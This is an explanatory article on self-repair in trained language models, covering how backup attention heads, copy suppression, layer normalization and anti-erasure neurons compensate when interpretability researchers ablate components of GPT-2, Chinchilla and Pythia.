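# Self-correcting behaviour in trained neural networks and the search for its mechanism

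## What self-regulation in a trained model means, and what would explain it

A neural network regulates itself when a change inside it reduces the effect of a disturbance on some quantity. Some trained networks do this although nobody designed them to. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this answer to a few internal parts, called name-mover heads, that copy the name to the output. When they disabled all of these heads at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, and other heads supplied the name instead.

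Similar behaviour appears in different settings. Some models' internal activity drifts back towards normal after a small push, some models return to the question after an experimenter forces them off it, and some training runs hold a quantity near a fixed level. Researchers study these under separate names (self-repair, error correction, steering resistance, edge of stability), and no established field joins them. Calling the behaviour regulation need not imply a purpose. Krippendorff, in a glossary entry on the Principia Cybernetica Web, a site about control and feedback, gives the thermostat as an example and notes that regulation implies neither learning nor intelligence.

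### Disturbance, steady quantity and shortfall

A useful description of self-correcting behaviour includes the disturbance, the quantity that stays steady, and the shortfall, which is the measured distance from perfect correction. In the example, the disturbance is disabling the name-mover heads, the quantity is the gap between the model's scores for the two names, and the shortfall is 5% of that gap.

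The choice of quantity matters. GPT-2 small answers "Mary" whenever the gap is above zero, so the number of correct answers could stay the same even if the gap shrank by half. The drop in the quantity also has to be compared with how far it would have fallen if nothing else in the model had changed. If the gap fell by 5% and the disabled heads had supplied half of it, the rest of the model made up 45 of the 50 percentage points that would have been lost. If those heads had supplied only 6% of the gap, the rest of the model made up just one point of six, and there is little to explain.

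Systems can stay steady in very different ways. A thermostat is a feedback loop of the kind that *Regulation in ecological systems* (Leite, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes: a sensor detects a deviation, a regulator responds to it, and an effector (the heater) counteracts it. A marble in a bowl also returns to its place after a nudge, but it does so because the walls slope, and nothing measures its position. Someone who only watched the temperature and the marble could not tell these mechanisms apart, but interfering with them reveals the difference. Holding an ice cube against the thermostat's sensor makes the heater run in a warm room, and cutting the thermostat's wire stops the correction without changing the room. The marble has no such parts to interfere with, so changing how it returns would require reshaping the bowl.

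Biologists have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015) complain that their field catalogues compensation by its effects and seldom asks how an organism achieves it. They reserve the word "regulation" for what a dedicated subsystem does, such as the receptors and signalling proteins that alter how a bacterium swims when the chemicals around it change. When many coupled processes absorb a disturbance together without such a subsystem, they call it "dynamic stability". Examples of both kinds are not always easy to find. Leite and colleagues looked through the ecological literature, which uses the word "regulation" freely, and found no study that proposed a dedicated regulating subsystem. "Self-regulating behaviour" is the wider term and covers both the thermostat and the marble.

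### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It begins as a code for the token and its position, and every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result:

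final vector = starting vector + the sum of all components' outputs

The components are mainly attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head moves information between positions. In the example, a name-mover head at the last word attends to "Mary" and copies the name to that position. An MLP layer processes the vector at each position separately, using simple units called neurons. If the vector contains information about the Eiffel Tower, the layer might make "Paris" a more likely prediction. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

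At the end, the model normalizes the vector, or rescales it to a standard size, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. This produces one score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A last step turns the logits into probabilities.

Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can calculate what a single component's output adds to the logit for "Mary". This is the component's direct effect. Its total effect can be quite different, because every later component reads a residual stream that includes its output. If a researcher deletes a head in layer 9, the heads in layers 10 and 11 receive different input, so their outputs change too. Removing a large contribution from the sum may also cause the final normalization to enlarge everything that remains, which can restore part of a lost logit even if no other component changes what it does.

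### Ways of interfering with a model

Ablation is the replacement of a component's output by some other value, so as to learn what the component contributed. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens it to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer the function of a brain region from what an animal or patient can no longer do. The common forms differ in the substitute:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. The name-mover head then writes nothing at all.
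- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many inputs, so that the head writes a blend of many names.
- Resample ablation puts in the output from one other input. The head writes "Tom", taken from a sentence about Tom.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant background, which zeroing removes along with the name. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the chosen inputs (the fact that the head writes some name) and removes what varies (which name it writes). *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that resample ablation differs from mean ablation because it averages the effects of many separate insertions instead of inserting an average activation.

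Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. To make the answers angrier, for example, an experimenter could subtract the model's average activation on calm text from its average on angry text and add the difference at every position. The vector may also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. These directions are called SAE latents, and one might be active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and inactive elsewhere. The list depends partly on the autoencoder size the experimenter chooses, because a larger autoencoder may split one latent into several more specific ones.

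### What a mechanistic explanation has to deliver

"The room stays at 20 degrees" describes a behaviour but doesn't explain it, however exactly it holds. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take a stricter idea of explanation from the philosophy of science, in which an explanation must describe the parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon. For a network, this means identifying the parts, what each does, and how they interact. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the work as breaking a behaviour into sub-functions, assigning each to a place in the system, and reassembling the whole. A list of attention heads that became more active after an ablation gets only as far as assigning sub-functions to places.

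A mechanistic explanation need not be in terms of a network's smallest parts. Williams and colleagues argue against the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition, so an account in terms of attention heads can be as mechanistic as one in terms of neurons. However, it leaves open how each head carries out its part of the computation.

An explanation should also predict the results of interventions nobody has tried yet. An explanation of how a thermostat works, for example, predicts that holding an ice cube against its sensor will turn the heating on, even in a warm room. Kästner and Crook give an example from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this mistake, but it was easy to explain and predict once researchers had found neurons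 in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

Finally, the account must make clear how much of the effect it covers. Wang and colleagues propose three tests for this that apply to any circuit, meaning any set of components proposed as responsible for a behaviour. A circuit is *faithful* if it alone performs about as well as the whole model, *complete* if it still matches the model after the same parts are knocked out of both, and *minimal* if every part makes a difference. Faithfulness is not enough on its own because of compensation. If a model has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which suffices for the answer, an account of only one would be perfectly faithful but would wrongly predict that the model fails when that circuit is removed. Testing for completeness would expose the error, but the number of subsets to check doubles with every added part,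 so in practice researchers test a sample.

Whether scientists may rely on a regularity before anyone has such an account is a matter of dispute among philosophers.

### Dedicated mechanism, by-product or artefact

An observed correction may come from a dedicated mechanism, meaning a part or circuit that training shaped to do the correcting. It may instead be a by-product of parts that are doing something else, or a measurement artefact caused by how the experimenter disturbed or measured the model. More than one of these explanations can apply, each accounting for part of the same measured effect.

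The best evidence for a dedicated mechanism is a part whose removal ends the correction but leaves undisturbed performance unchanged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses a related test. It ablates a set of heads, repeats the ablation with one candidate part held fixed, and attributes the difference in performance to repair through that part. The test locates the repair but does not show what the part is for. A head that does little on sentences about Mary and John may be active on other text, and Wang and colleagues note that redundancy is more likely to appear when a study covers only a narrow range of what a model was trained on. To show that training shaped a part for correction, one would want to train comparable networks with and without whatever might reward correction, and see whether the part still forms.

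A by-product can look like self-regulation. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit for "Mary", another subtracts 1 in proportion to what the first head writes, and the rest of the model adds 1, for a total of 3. If the first head is deleted, simply subtracting its 3 predicts a logit of 0. But the second head now has nothing to oppose, so the logit is 1. A third of the predicted loss is recovered, though no component has started doing anything new. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call such an opposing component a counterweight.

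They also explain why the usual experiment, deleting a component, cannot identify a dedicated mechanism for self-correction. A deletion gives a single measurement, which is equally consistent with a part that switches on after damage and a part that responds in proportion to it. They propose weakening the signal in steps instead. A part that switches on should stay at its resting level up to some threshold and then rise, whereas a proportional response should follow a straight line. A straight line makes it more plausible that self-correction is a by-product, but does not prove it, since an engineer can also build a controller that responds in proportion. Stronger evidence would be a prediction of the correction's size from the intact model alone, together with a failure to find any part that can be removed without harming ordinary performance.

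If a correction is an artefact of the ablation method, its size should depend on which method is used. When a correction is large under zero ablation and nearly absent under resample ablation, setting activations to zero is a likely cause. Agreement between methods is only limited evidence that the correction is real, because all of them can share a flaw.

### States that no input produces

These ablation methods share a flaw, which is that they can put a model into an internal state that no text would cause. During training, later layers only received combinations of activity that arise together. If a head writes "Tom" while the rest of the residual stream carries traces of "Mary", the later layers receive a combination that does not arise naturally, even though each part is natural on its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore distinguish two effects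 of a substitute value. It deletes information, as intended, and it may also "spoof" the later layers by inserting false or contradictory information.

To measure how much spoofing matters, Li and Janson searched for the constant substitute that does the least harm and compared it with the usual ones, using GPT-2 small and the same name-completion task. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11% of the damage of zero ablation, 18% of that of resample ablation and 33% of that of mean ablation. All of these methods remove the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the excess damage to spoofing. This means that later components routinely react to the substitute as well as to the lost information. In these measurements that reaction increased the damage, but it could also push the output back towards the original answer, producing a false correction.

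Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a very small network to show how an intervention can produce the expected result through a mechanism the network does not use on natural inputs. The network reads four numbers and answers "class A" if the outputs of three units add up to more than zero. One of these units computes the first number plus the second, minus the third, minus the fourth, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class-B input (0, 0, 1, 0), as in activation steering, gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This unit then outputs 0.5, the other two output zero, and the answer changes to A. An observer would conclude that the added vector carries the network's natural signal for class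 A, but the change came entirely from a unit that plays no part in recognising A on natural inputs.

Averages can be unreliable too. The two natural class-A inputs in this network are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives a total of exactly zero, so the network does not classify it as an A.

In real models, Grant and colleagues found that added mean-difference vectors and SAE reconstructions both shift activations away from their natural distribution. They do not conclude that such experiments are worthless. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and whether it matters depends on the claim. Unnatural activations are acceptable in a study of how a model responds to steering, but they are a problem when the same experiment is used as evidence of what the model does on ordinary text. In that case, the experimenter should keep the disturbance within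 the range of natural activations and check whether it activates any units that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

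## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the heads that can replace GPT-2 small's name movers while studying one narrow grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical sentence, like the one about Mary and John, introduces two people, repeats one of them as the giver, and stops just before the receiver's name. They generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its margin, the logit for the receiver's name minus the logit for the giver's. Across 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the receiver's name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

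### How the model finds the name

The task can be solved by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe does roughly this with 26 attention heads. Some heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before. Others carry this information to the last word of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John" and towards "Mary". The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.

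Wang and colleagues identified the name movers by their direct effects. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence about three unrelated people, and held the other heads fixed. The margin fell sharply for three heads. The weights of these heads suggest that they copy names in general. When the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended to a single name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

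Replacing two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, in the same way raised the margin. These heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, so Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers.

### Removing the name movers

Most functions in the circuit are performed by several heads, and the researchers ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed another. This caused a surprisingly small loss of 5%, and they then measured direct effects again in the ablated model. Heads that had contributed little before now contributed the most. Head 10.7 had even switched from lowering the score for "Mary" to raising it. The researchers kept eight of the newly important heads and named them backup name movers. They described their cut-off, an effect of 2%, as arbitrary.

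The eight backup heads differ from one another in the intact model. Four attend and write much as the name movers do, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one follows the second "John". Their common feature is how much they matter after the ablation, so a single explanation may not fit them all.

Even with the backups included, the circuit failed the hardest completeness test. In the worst case, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model left their margins 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original margin. The sets of heads that caused such large differences usually spanned several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

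### Copy suppression

Part of the compensation has a fairly detailed explanation, which starts from the negative head 10.7. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied this head on ordinary web text and found that it does one main thing, in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
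3. It lowers the logit for "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

The evidence comes from the head's weights as well as its behaviour. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For about 96%, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except these two operations, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

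On an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the head attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less from the logit. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing the name movers' input to the two negative heads with input from a sentence about other people. Both heads' preference for "Mary" over "John" almost disappeared.

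The two negative heads supplied 39% of the total change in later heads' contributions to the margin after the ablation. A head whose contribution goes from −1.0 to −0.4, to take invented numbers, has added 0.6 to the repair even though it still opposes the right answer. This part of the repair looks like a by-product of normal behaviour. Head 10.7 suppresses repeated predictions throughout ordinary text, and it suppresses them less whenever the prediction is weaker, whether or not the model has been damaged. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that the IOI heads whose response fits their proposed law are counterweights already active in the intact model.

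Judging by the weights, when a name mover head copies a name, its output makes the backup heads attend less to that name. Removing the name movers removes this inhibition, so the backup heads attend more to "Mary". Because they copy what they attend to, the logit for "Mary" rises.

### Conditional co-ablation

Ablating heads one at a time gives a poor picture of such a system. The name movers look unimportant because other heads make up for them, and the backups look unimportant because the name movers are still there. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes a way of finding the backups. The analyst chooses a primary set, here the three name movers, and ablates every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already gone. Each head then receives a score:

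score = size of its effect with the primary set removed − size of its effect in the intact model

Ablating a head changes the logits of all 50,257 possible next tokens. The size of the effect is the variance of these changes across tokens, weighted by the probability the intact model gave each token and averaged over the prompts. A change that shifts every logit equally has an effect of zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The calculation does not use the correct answer. A head whose ablation has an equally large effect in both conditions scores zero, however large that effect is.

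Why not look for backups in the intact model? The paper answers with a small construction. Suppose that a primary part P has the value 1 when it is present and 0 when someone removes it. Two heads, B and N, both have an activity of 1, and the output is

P + (1 − P) × B

While P is 1, the second term is zero, so deleting B or changing it slightly has no effect on the output. The same is true of N, which is not in the formula. Any score based on a head's own activity, its gradient (how the output responds to a tiny change in the head) and the effect of deleting it alone must therefore be the same for B and N. Without P, however, B alone supplies the whole answer.

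This proves that such a case can exist, but the proof covers only a perfectly dormant backup and those three kinds of measurement. Other signs in the intact model, such as what a head attends to, might still reveal a real backup.

The score also has a simple relation to the interactions between heads. Take one primary head A and one backup B, with invented numbers:

| Heads removed | Loss of margin |
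|---|---|
| A | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 |
| A and B | 2.3 |

If the two heads worked independently, removing both would cost 0.3. The extra 2.0 is their interaction. With A already gone, removing B costs 2.3 − 0.2 = 2.1, which is B's own effect of 0.1 plus the interaction of 2.0. The growth in B's effect is therefore exactly the interaction. (The published score subtracts squared sizes, so with these single numbers it would be 2.1² − 0.1² = 4.4.)

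With two primary heads, the growth in B's effect is the sum of B's interaction with each one and a three-way interaction. Larger primary sets add more terms. Conditional co-ablation saves compute by measuring the total without testing every combination. But the total does not show which primary head a backup depends on, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel. The decomposition is also pure arithmetic that holds for any system whose parts can be removed, so it doesn't explain why B responds.

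### Which heads carry the repair

In the paper's main experiment, zero-ablating the three name movers lowered the margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or 11%. Wang and colleagues found a 5% loss using mean ablation and a wider range of sentences. Removing only the eight backups lowered the margin by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of their individual losses (0.67). For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was close to the sum. About half of the margin remained without the eleven heads, so other parts of the model must also contribute to it.

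The name movers had directly contributed 2.52 to the margin. After their removal, the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. That of the other 133 heads, which include the two negative name movers, rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. Roughly half of the compensation among attention heads thus came from outside the backup group, as one would expect if copy suppression accounts for much of the compensation.

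The backups seem to increase their output gradually rather than switch on at a threshold. When the researchers weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose by nearly the same amount at each step, reaching 15% above normal when the name movers were fully removed. The backups also contribute something in the intact model, so they are only loosely "dormant".

To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the 141 heads outside the primary set and checked how high the eight known backups ranked. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

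| Basis of the ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score from the intact model (a gradient-based estimate of the head's effect) | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Attention to the correct name in the intact model | 0.96 |

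The large gap between 0.665 and 0.941 supports comparing the two conditions, but two other measures, both taken on the intact model, do about as well. Real backups evidently leave traces before any damage, in what they attend to and when they are active, that the standard attribution scores miss. The attention measure requires the analyst to know in advance what a name mover attends to. Although 0.941 is a high score for the ranking as a whole, only four of the eight backups are among its top eight heads.

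Several controls make it unlikely that the score responds to just any disturbance. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that most closely matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in how far their removal shifted the output. Using these sets instead of the name movers as the primary set gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Replacing zero ablation with mean, resample or random-noise ablation gave ROC-AUCs between 0.961 and 0.974, so the ranking does not depend on using zero ablation.

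Normalization was another possible source of error. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair they found on ordinary text to the rescaling that follows an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore repeated the ablations with the model's normalization factors frozen at their intact values. The ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads turned negative. Rescaling added noise to the ranking but accounted for only a small part of the backups' growth.

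A high rank alone does not show that a head repairs anything, so the researchers also removed the name movers while freezing chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model. Freezing the eight known backups reduced the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight top-scoring heads reduced it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. The score is a much less reliable guide to how much each individual head repairs. Across tests with the name movers and three other primary sets, its rank correlation with repair measured by freezing averaged only 0.12.

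Adding the top-scoring heads also made the account of the circuit more complete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures incompleteness as the difference in how strongly the circuit and the whole model respond when the name movers are removed. Without backups, the difference was 0.47. Adding the eight top-scoring heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding the eight known backups reduced it to 0.30 and adding random heads raised it to 0.50. Choosing heads by the size of their effect after the removal, without comparison to the intact model, reduced the difference the most, to 0.18.

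The researchers argue that this simpler choice finds generally influential heads instead of the missing backups. Removing the name movers and the heads it selected left margins that differed by an average of 1.71 from those after removing the known backups. The average difference was 0.99 for heads selected by conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads, so the co-ablation heads are closer but still an imperfect substitute for the known group.

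### Other models

Only GPT-2 small has a documented list of backup heads, so the researchers used a different test for eight other models, ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how well it predicted the second copy. Much of this prediction relies on induction heads, which find the earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. The researchers removed the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, then ten more heads chosen by score.

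Removing the ten chosen heads did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, by factors from 1.9 to 22. Random heads are a weak comparison. In three of the models, removing the ten next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the chosen ten. Averaged over model families, removing the heads picked by the best attribution score from the intact model did 6.9 times as much damage as removing random heads, slightly more than the 6.7 times for conditional co-ablation. The clear advantage of conditional co-ablation in GPT-2 small therefore did not carry over to this test. The test also measures how important the chosen heads are after the initial removal, so it cannot confirm that they had taken over a lost function.

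### Why the heads respond, and why they formed

These experiments trace much of the repair to particular heads, but the signal that controls the backup heads is still unclear. McDougall and colleagues tested the most obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit for "Mary". Removing the name movers changes the input to later heads, and the researchers took this direction out of those changes while leaving the rest in place. Most backup heads responded much as before, so something else in the name movers' output must control them. The researchers do not know what it represents. Even the negative heads respond partly to this unidentified signal, although the prediction of "Mary" explains their behaviour fairly well.

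It is also unclear why training produced backup heads. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout as the cause. This training technique randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero, which could reward a model for coping with missing parts. If so, backup heads would be closer to a dedicated repair mechanism. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so at least that part of the repair does not require it. Backup heads work differently and may still depend on dropout.

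McDougall and colleagues offer three tentative explanations for the suppression heads, all unrelated to damage. The heads may reduce overconfidence, since a wrong prediction made with near certainty produces a very large loss in training. They may correct earlier heads that copy words too readily. Or they may counter a tendency to repeat the current word, which arises when a model uses the same matrix to read input tokens and to score output tokens. This last explanation cannot apply to the Pythia models, which use separate matrices. To test the second explanation, McDougall and colleagues propose examining copies of a model saved during training to see whether suppression heads appear at the same time as the copying they suppress.

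## Compensation across whole language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a model more than fifty times the size of GPT-2 small on questions of fact. They found compensation similar to that of backup heads, so the behaviour is not limited to one small model and one artificial task. The result raised the question of why training would produce it. Nobody deletes parts of a language model during ordinary use, so an ability to compensate for deletions looks like wasted capacity.

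### The Hydra effect

The researchers used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model rated most likely. For each layer, they measured the direct effect of the layer's output on that logit and the total effect, which is the drop in the logit after resample ablation, averaged over outputs from 15 other prompts.

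For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also remove input that later layers depend on. The two measurements were also poorly correlated, except in the late layers.

To find out what made up the difference, the researchers ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, the direct effect of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They acknowledge that the name fits only loosely, because sometimes only one head becomes more important and the compensation is incomplete.

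The later MLP layers responded differently. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lower it most when an attention layer has raised it strongly. They lowered it less after that attention layer was ablated.

A toy model in the paper separates the two patterns. An early component contributes x, which normally equals u. A later component contributes f, and the output is x + f.

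- Erasure: f = −x, so the output is always 0.
- Self-repair: f = 0 while x equals u, and f = u otherwise, so the output is always u.

In both cases, deleting the early component sets x to 0 and leaves the output unchanged, so an experimenter who looked only at the output would call the component unimportant. But the erasing part offsets the early component all the time, whereas the repairing part does nothing until damage occurs.

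Chinchilla 7B shows both kinds of compensation. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle of the network, where the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most regular after ablations of attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' direct effects. Almost all of that response came from MLP layers that lowered the top token's logit less than before, and few attention heads took over. Attention layers contributed a much larger share after ablations of earlier layers.

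DeepMind had trained this model without dropout or any technique that skips whole layers. Compensation therefore does not require dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause of GPT-2's backup heads. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures instead that training updates may occasionally break a component by accident, and that this "natural dropout" would favour networks that can cope with the loss. The researchers did not test this idea, and they left open what the compensating heads respond to and whether the same heads compensate in different contexts.

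### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual statements are still a narrow kind of text, and a whole attention layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads while models processed ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the part of the expected loss that fails to appear:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Self-repair is the change in the correct next token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with one that adds almost nothing on average, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes elsewhere in the model have offset 60% of the lost direct effect.

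A negative self-repair value can mean two things, depending on how the removed head had affected the correct token's logit. If the head had been lowering the logit, its removal raises the logit and compensation lowers it again, so the self-repair is negative. But if the head had been raising the logit, a negative value means that later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this second case downstream breakage and do not count it as repair.

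They ran the experiment on models including several sizes of Pythia, two sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. For Pythia and GPT-2 they used a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text on which the Pythia models were trained, and for the other models they used fewer. Any one head has a large direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens, so an average over all tokens would mostly reflect those on which the head did little. They therefore averaged the self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

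Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still caused a small but noticeable loss. Compensation therefore occurs beyond sentences about Mary and John, and it doesn't require removing an entire layer.

### Repair by normalization

Some of the repair comes from the final normalization, which divides the final vector by a scaling factor S proportional to the vector's length. If an ablation shortens the vector, the new factor S′ is smaller than S, so the normalization enlarges every remaining contribution.

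Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for the simplest case, in which the head's output feeds only into the final vector. The logit before the ablation is the final vector's component in the direction of the correct token, divided by S. The ablation changes the vector by the difference between the head's new and old outputs, and the model divides the result by S′. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives:

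change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Take a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, an original logit of 15 and a change in direct effect of −0.5. These numbers are invented.

- The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30.
- The second term is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51.
- The logit changes by −0.21 instead of −0.5, so the self-repair is 0.29.

The 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss because it acts on the whole logit, which is much larger than one head's share of it. The rescaling also increases the correct token's lead over a competitor with a logit of 5 by 0.2, since the competitor gains only 0.1 from the first term.

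The vector should become shorter because a head often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Removing its output then shortens the vector, and an unrelated substitute is unlikely to restore the length. This happens most on tokens where the head has a large direct effect, since other components are probably predicting the same token. Choosing the top 2% of tokens therefore also selects those on which normalization repairs the most.

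In each layer of the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP receive the same input in parallel, so no component comes after the heads of the last layer. Any self-repair of those heads must therefore come from normalization, and Rushing and Nanda found some. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, they compared the scaling factors before and after ablation on the top 2% of tokens. The factor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

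Normalization repair is a by-product, because the normalization formula has no term for whether the model has lost something useful. Rescaling widens whatever lead a token already has, even if that token is the wrong answer. The size of the repair also depends on the ablation method, so a measurement that relies on zero ablation may include a large artefact.

Rushing and Nanda give a figure of around 30% for normalization's contribution to self-repair, but they are inconsistent about what it is a percentage of. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalization by the head's original direct effect, capped the result between 0 and 100%, and then averaged across tokens. This gives a share of the direct effect, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of the self-repair. For example, if a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the total repair is 0.3, with normalization contributing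 0.15, then normalization accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

Capping can also raise the average. Shares of +60% and −60% average to zero, but after capping they average to 30%, so pure noise could produce a positive result. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, since the scaling factor shrank on most tokens in the example above. Without the cap, however, a few extreme ratios made the averages impossible to interpret. Rushing and Nanda advise readers to treat the figure only as directional evidence that the effect exists and is not negligible.

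Later estimates vary with the task and the method. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that GPT-2's backup heads kept most of their growth when normalization was frozen. Ahmad and colleagues checked compensation in four larger models and attribute at most 4.5% of it to rescaling. Neither experiment measured repair of single heads on ordinary text, so the results do not directly contradict the 30% estimate.

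### Anti-erasure neurons

The second mechanism is the erasure seen in Chinchilla's late MLP layers, examined at the level of single neurons. Suppose that an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x instead of the x predicted by the direct effect. The difference, 0.7x, is the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

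A later component can compensate for the deletion of an early one only if it responds to the early one. If a third component caused both the early component's addition and the later one's subtraction, the subtraction would continue after the deletion and nothing would be repaired.

To look for such neurons, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They kept the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most, and on each token picked the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This choice guarantees that the neuron's contribution to the correct token's logit rose, but not that it was positive to begin with. In most cases the neuron had been lowering the logit and lowered it less after the ablation, although the layer as a whole usually raised it.

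A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. After one late head was ablated, the most helpful neuron compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens. But Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely change, while many of the others change slightly in both directions and largely cancel out. The top few can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair. In Llama-7B, typically only the most helpful neuron was an erasing one, so anti-erasure does not describe the model's other leading neurons.

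The neurons also differ from one prompt to another. For the head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens studied. This is evidence against a small group of neurons dedicated to repairing this head, because the same neurons should then keep appearing. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons suppress different groups of related words, as earlier work on "suppression neurons" had found. Each neuron would then take part in repair only when the words it suppresses are involved. On this account, anti-erasure looks like a by-product of that suppression, the MLP counterpart of copy suppression.

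### Variation between tokens

Neither mechanism predicts how much repair will occur on a given token. When Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of several heads in Pythia-410M, the points scattered widely. A head whose losses were partly repaired on average could have almost no repair on one token and be overcorrected on another, meaning that the model predicted the correct token better without the head. One head had large direct effects on many tokens, but the size of the effect did not clearly indicate how the logit would change.

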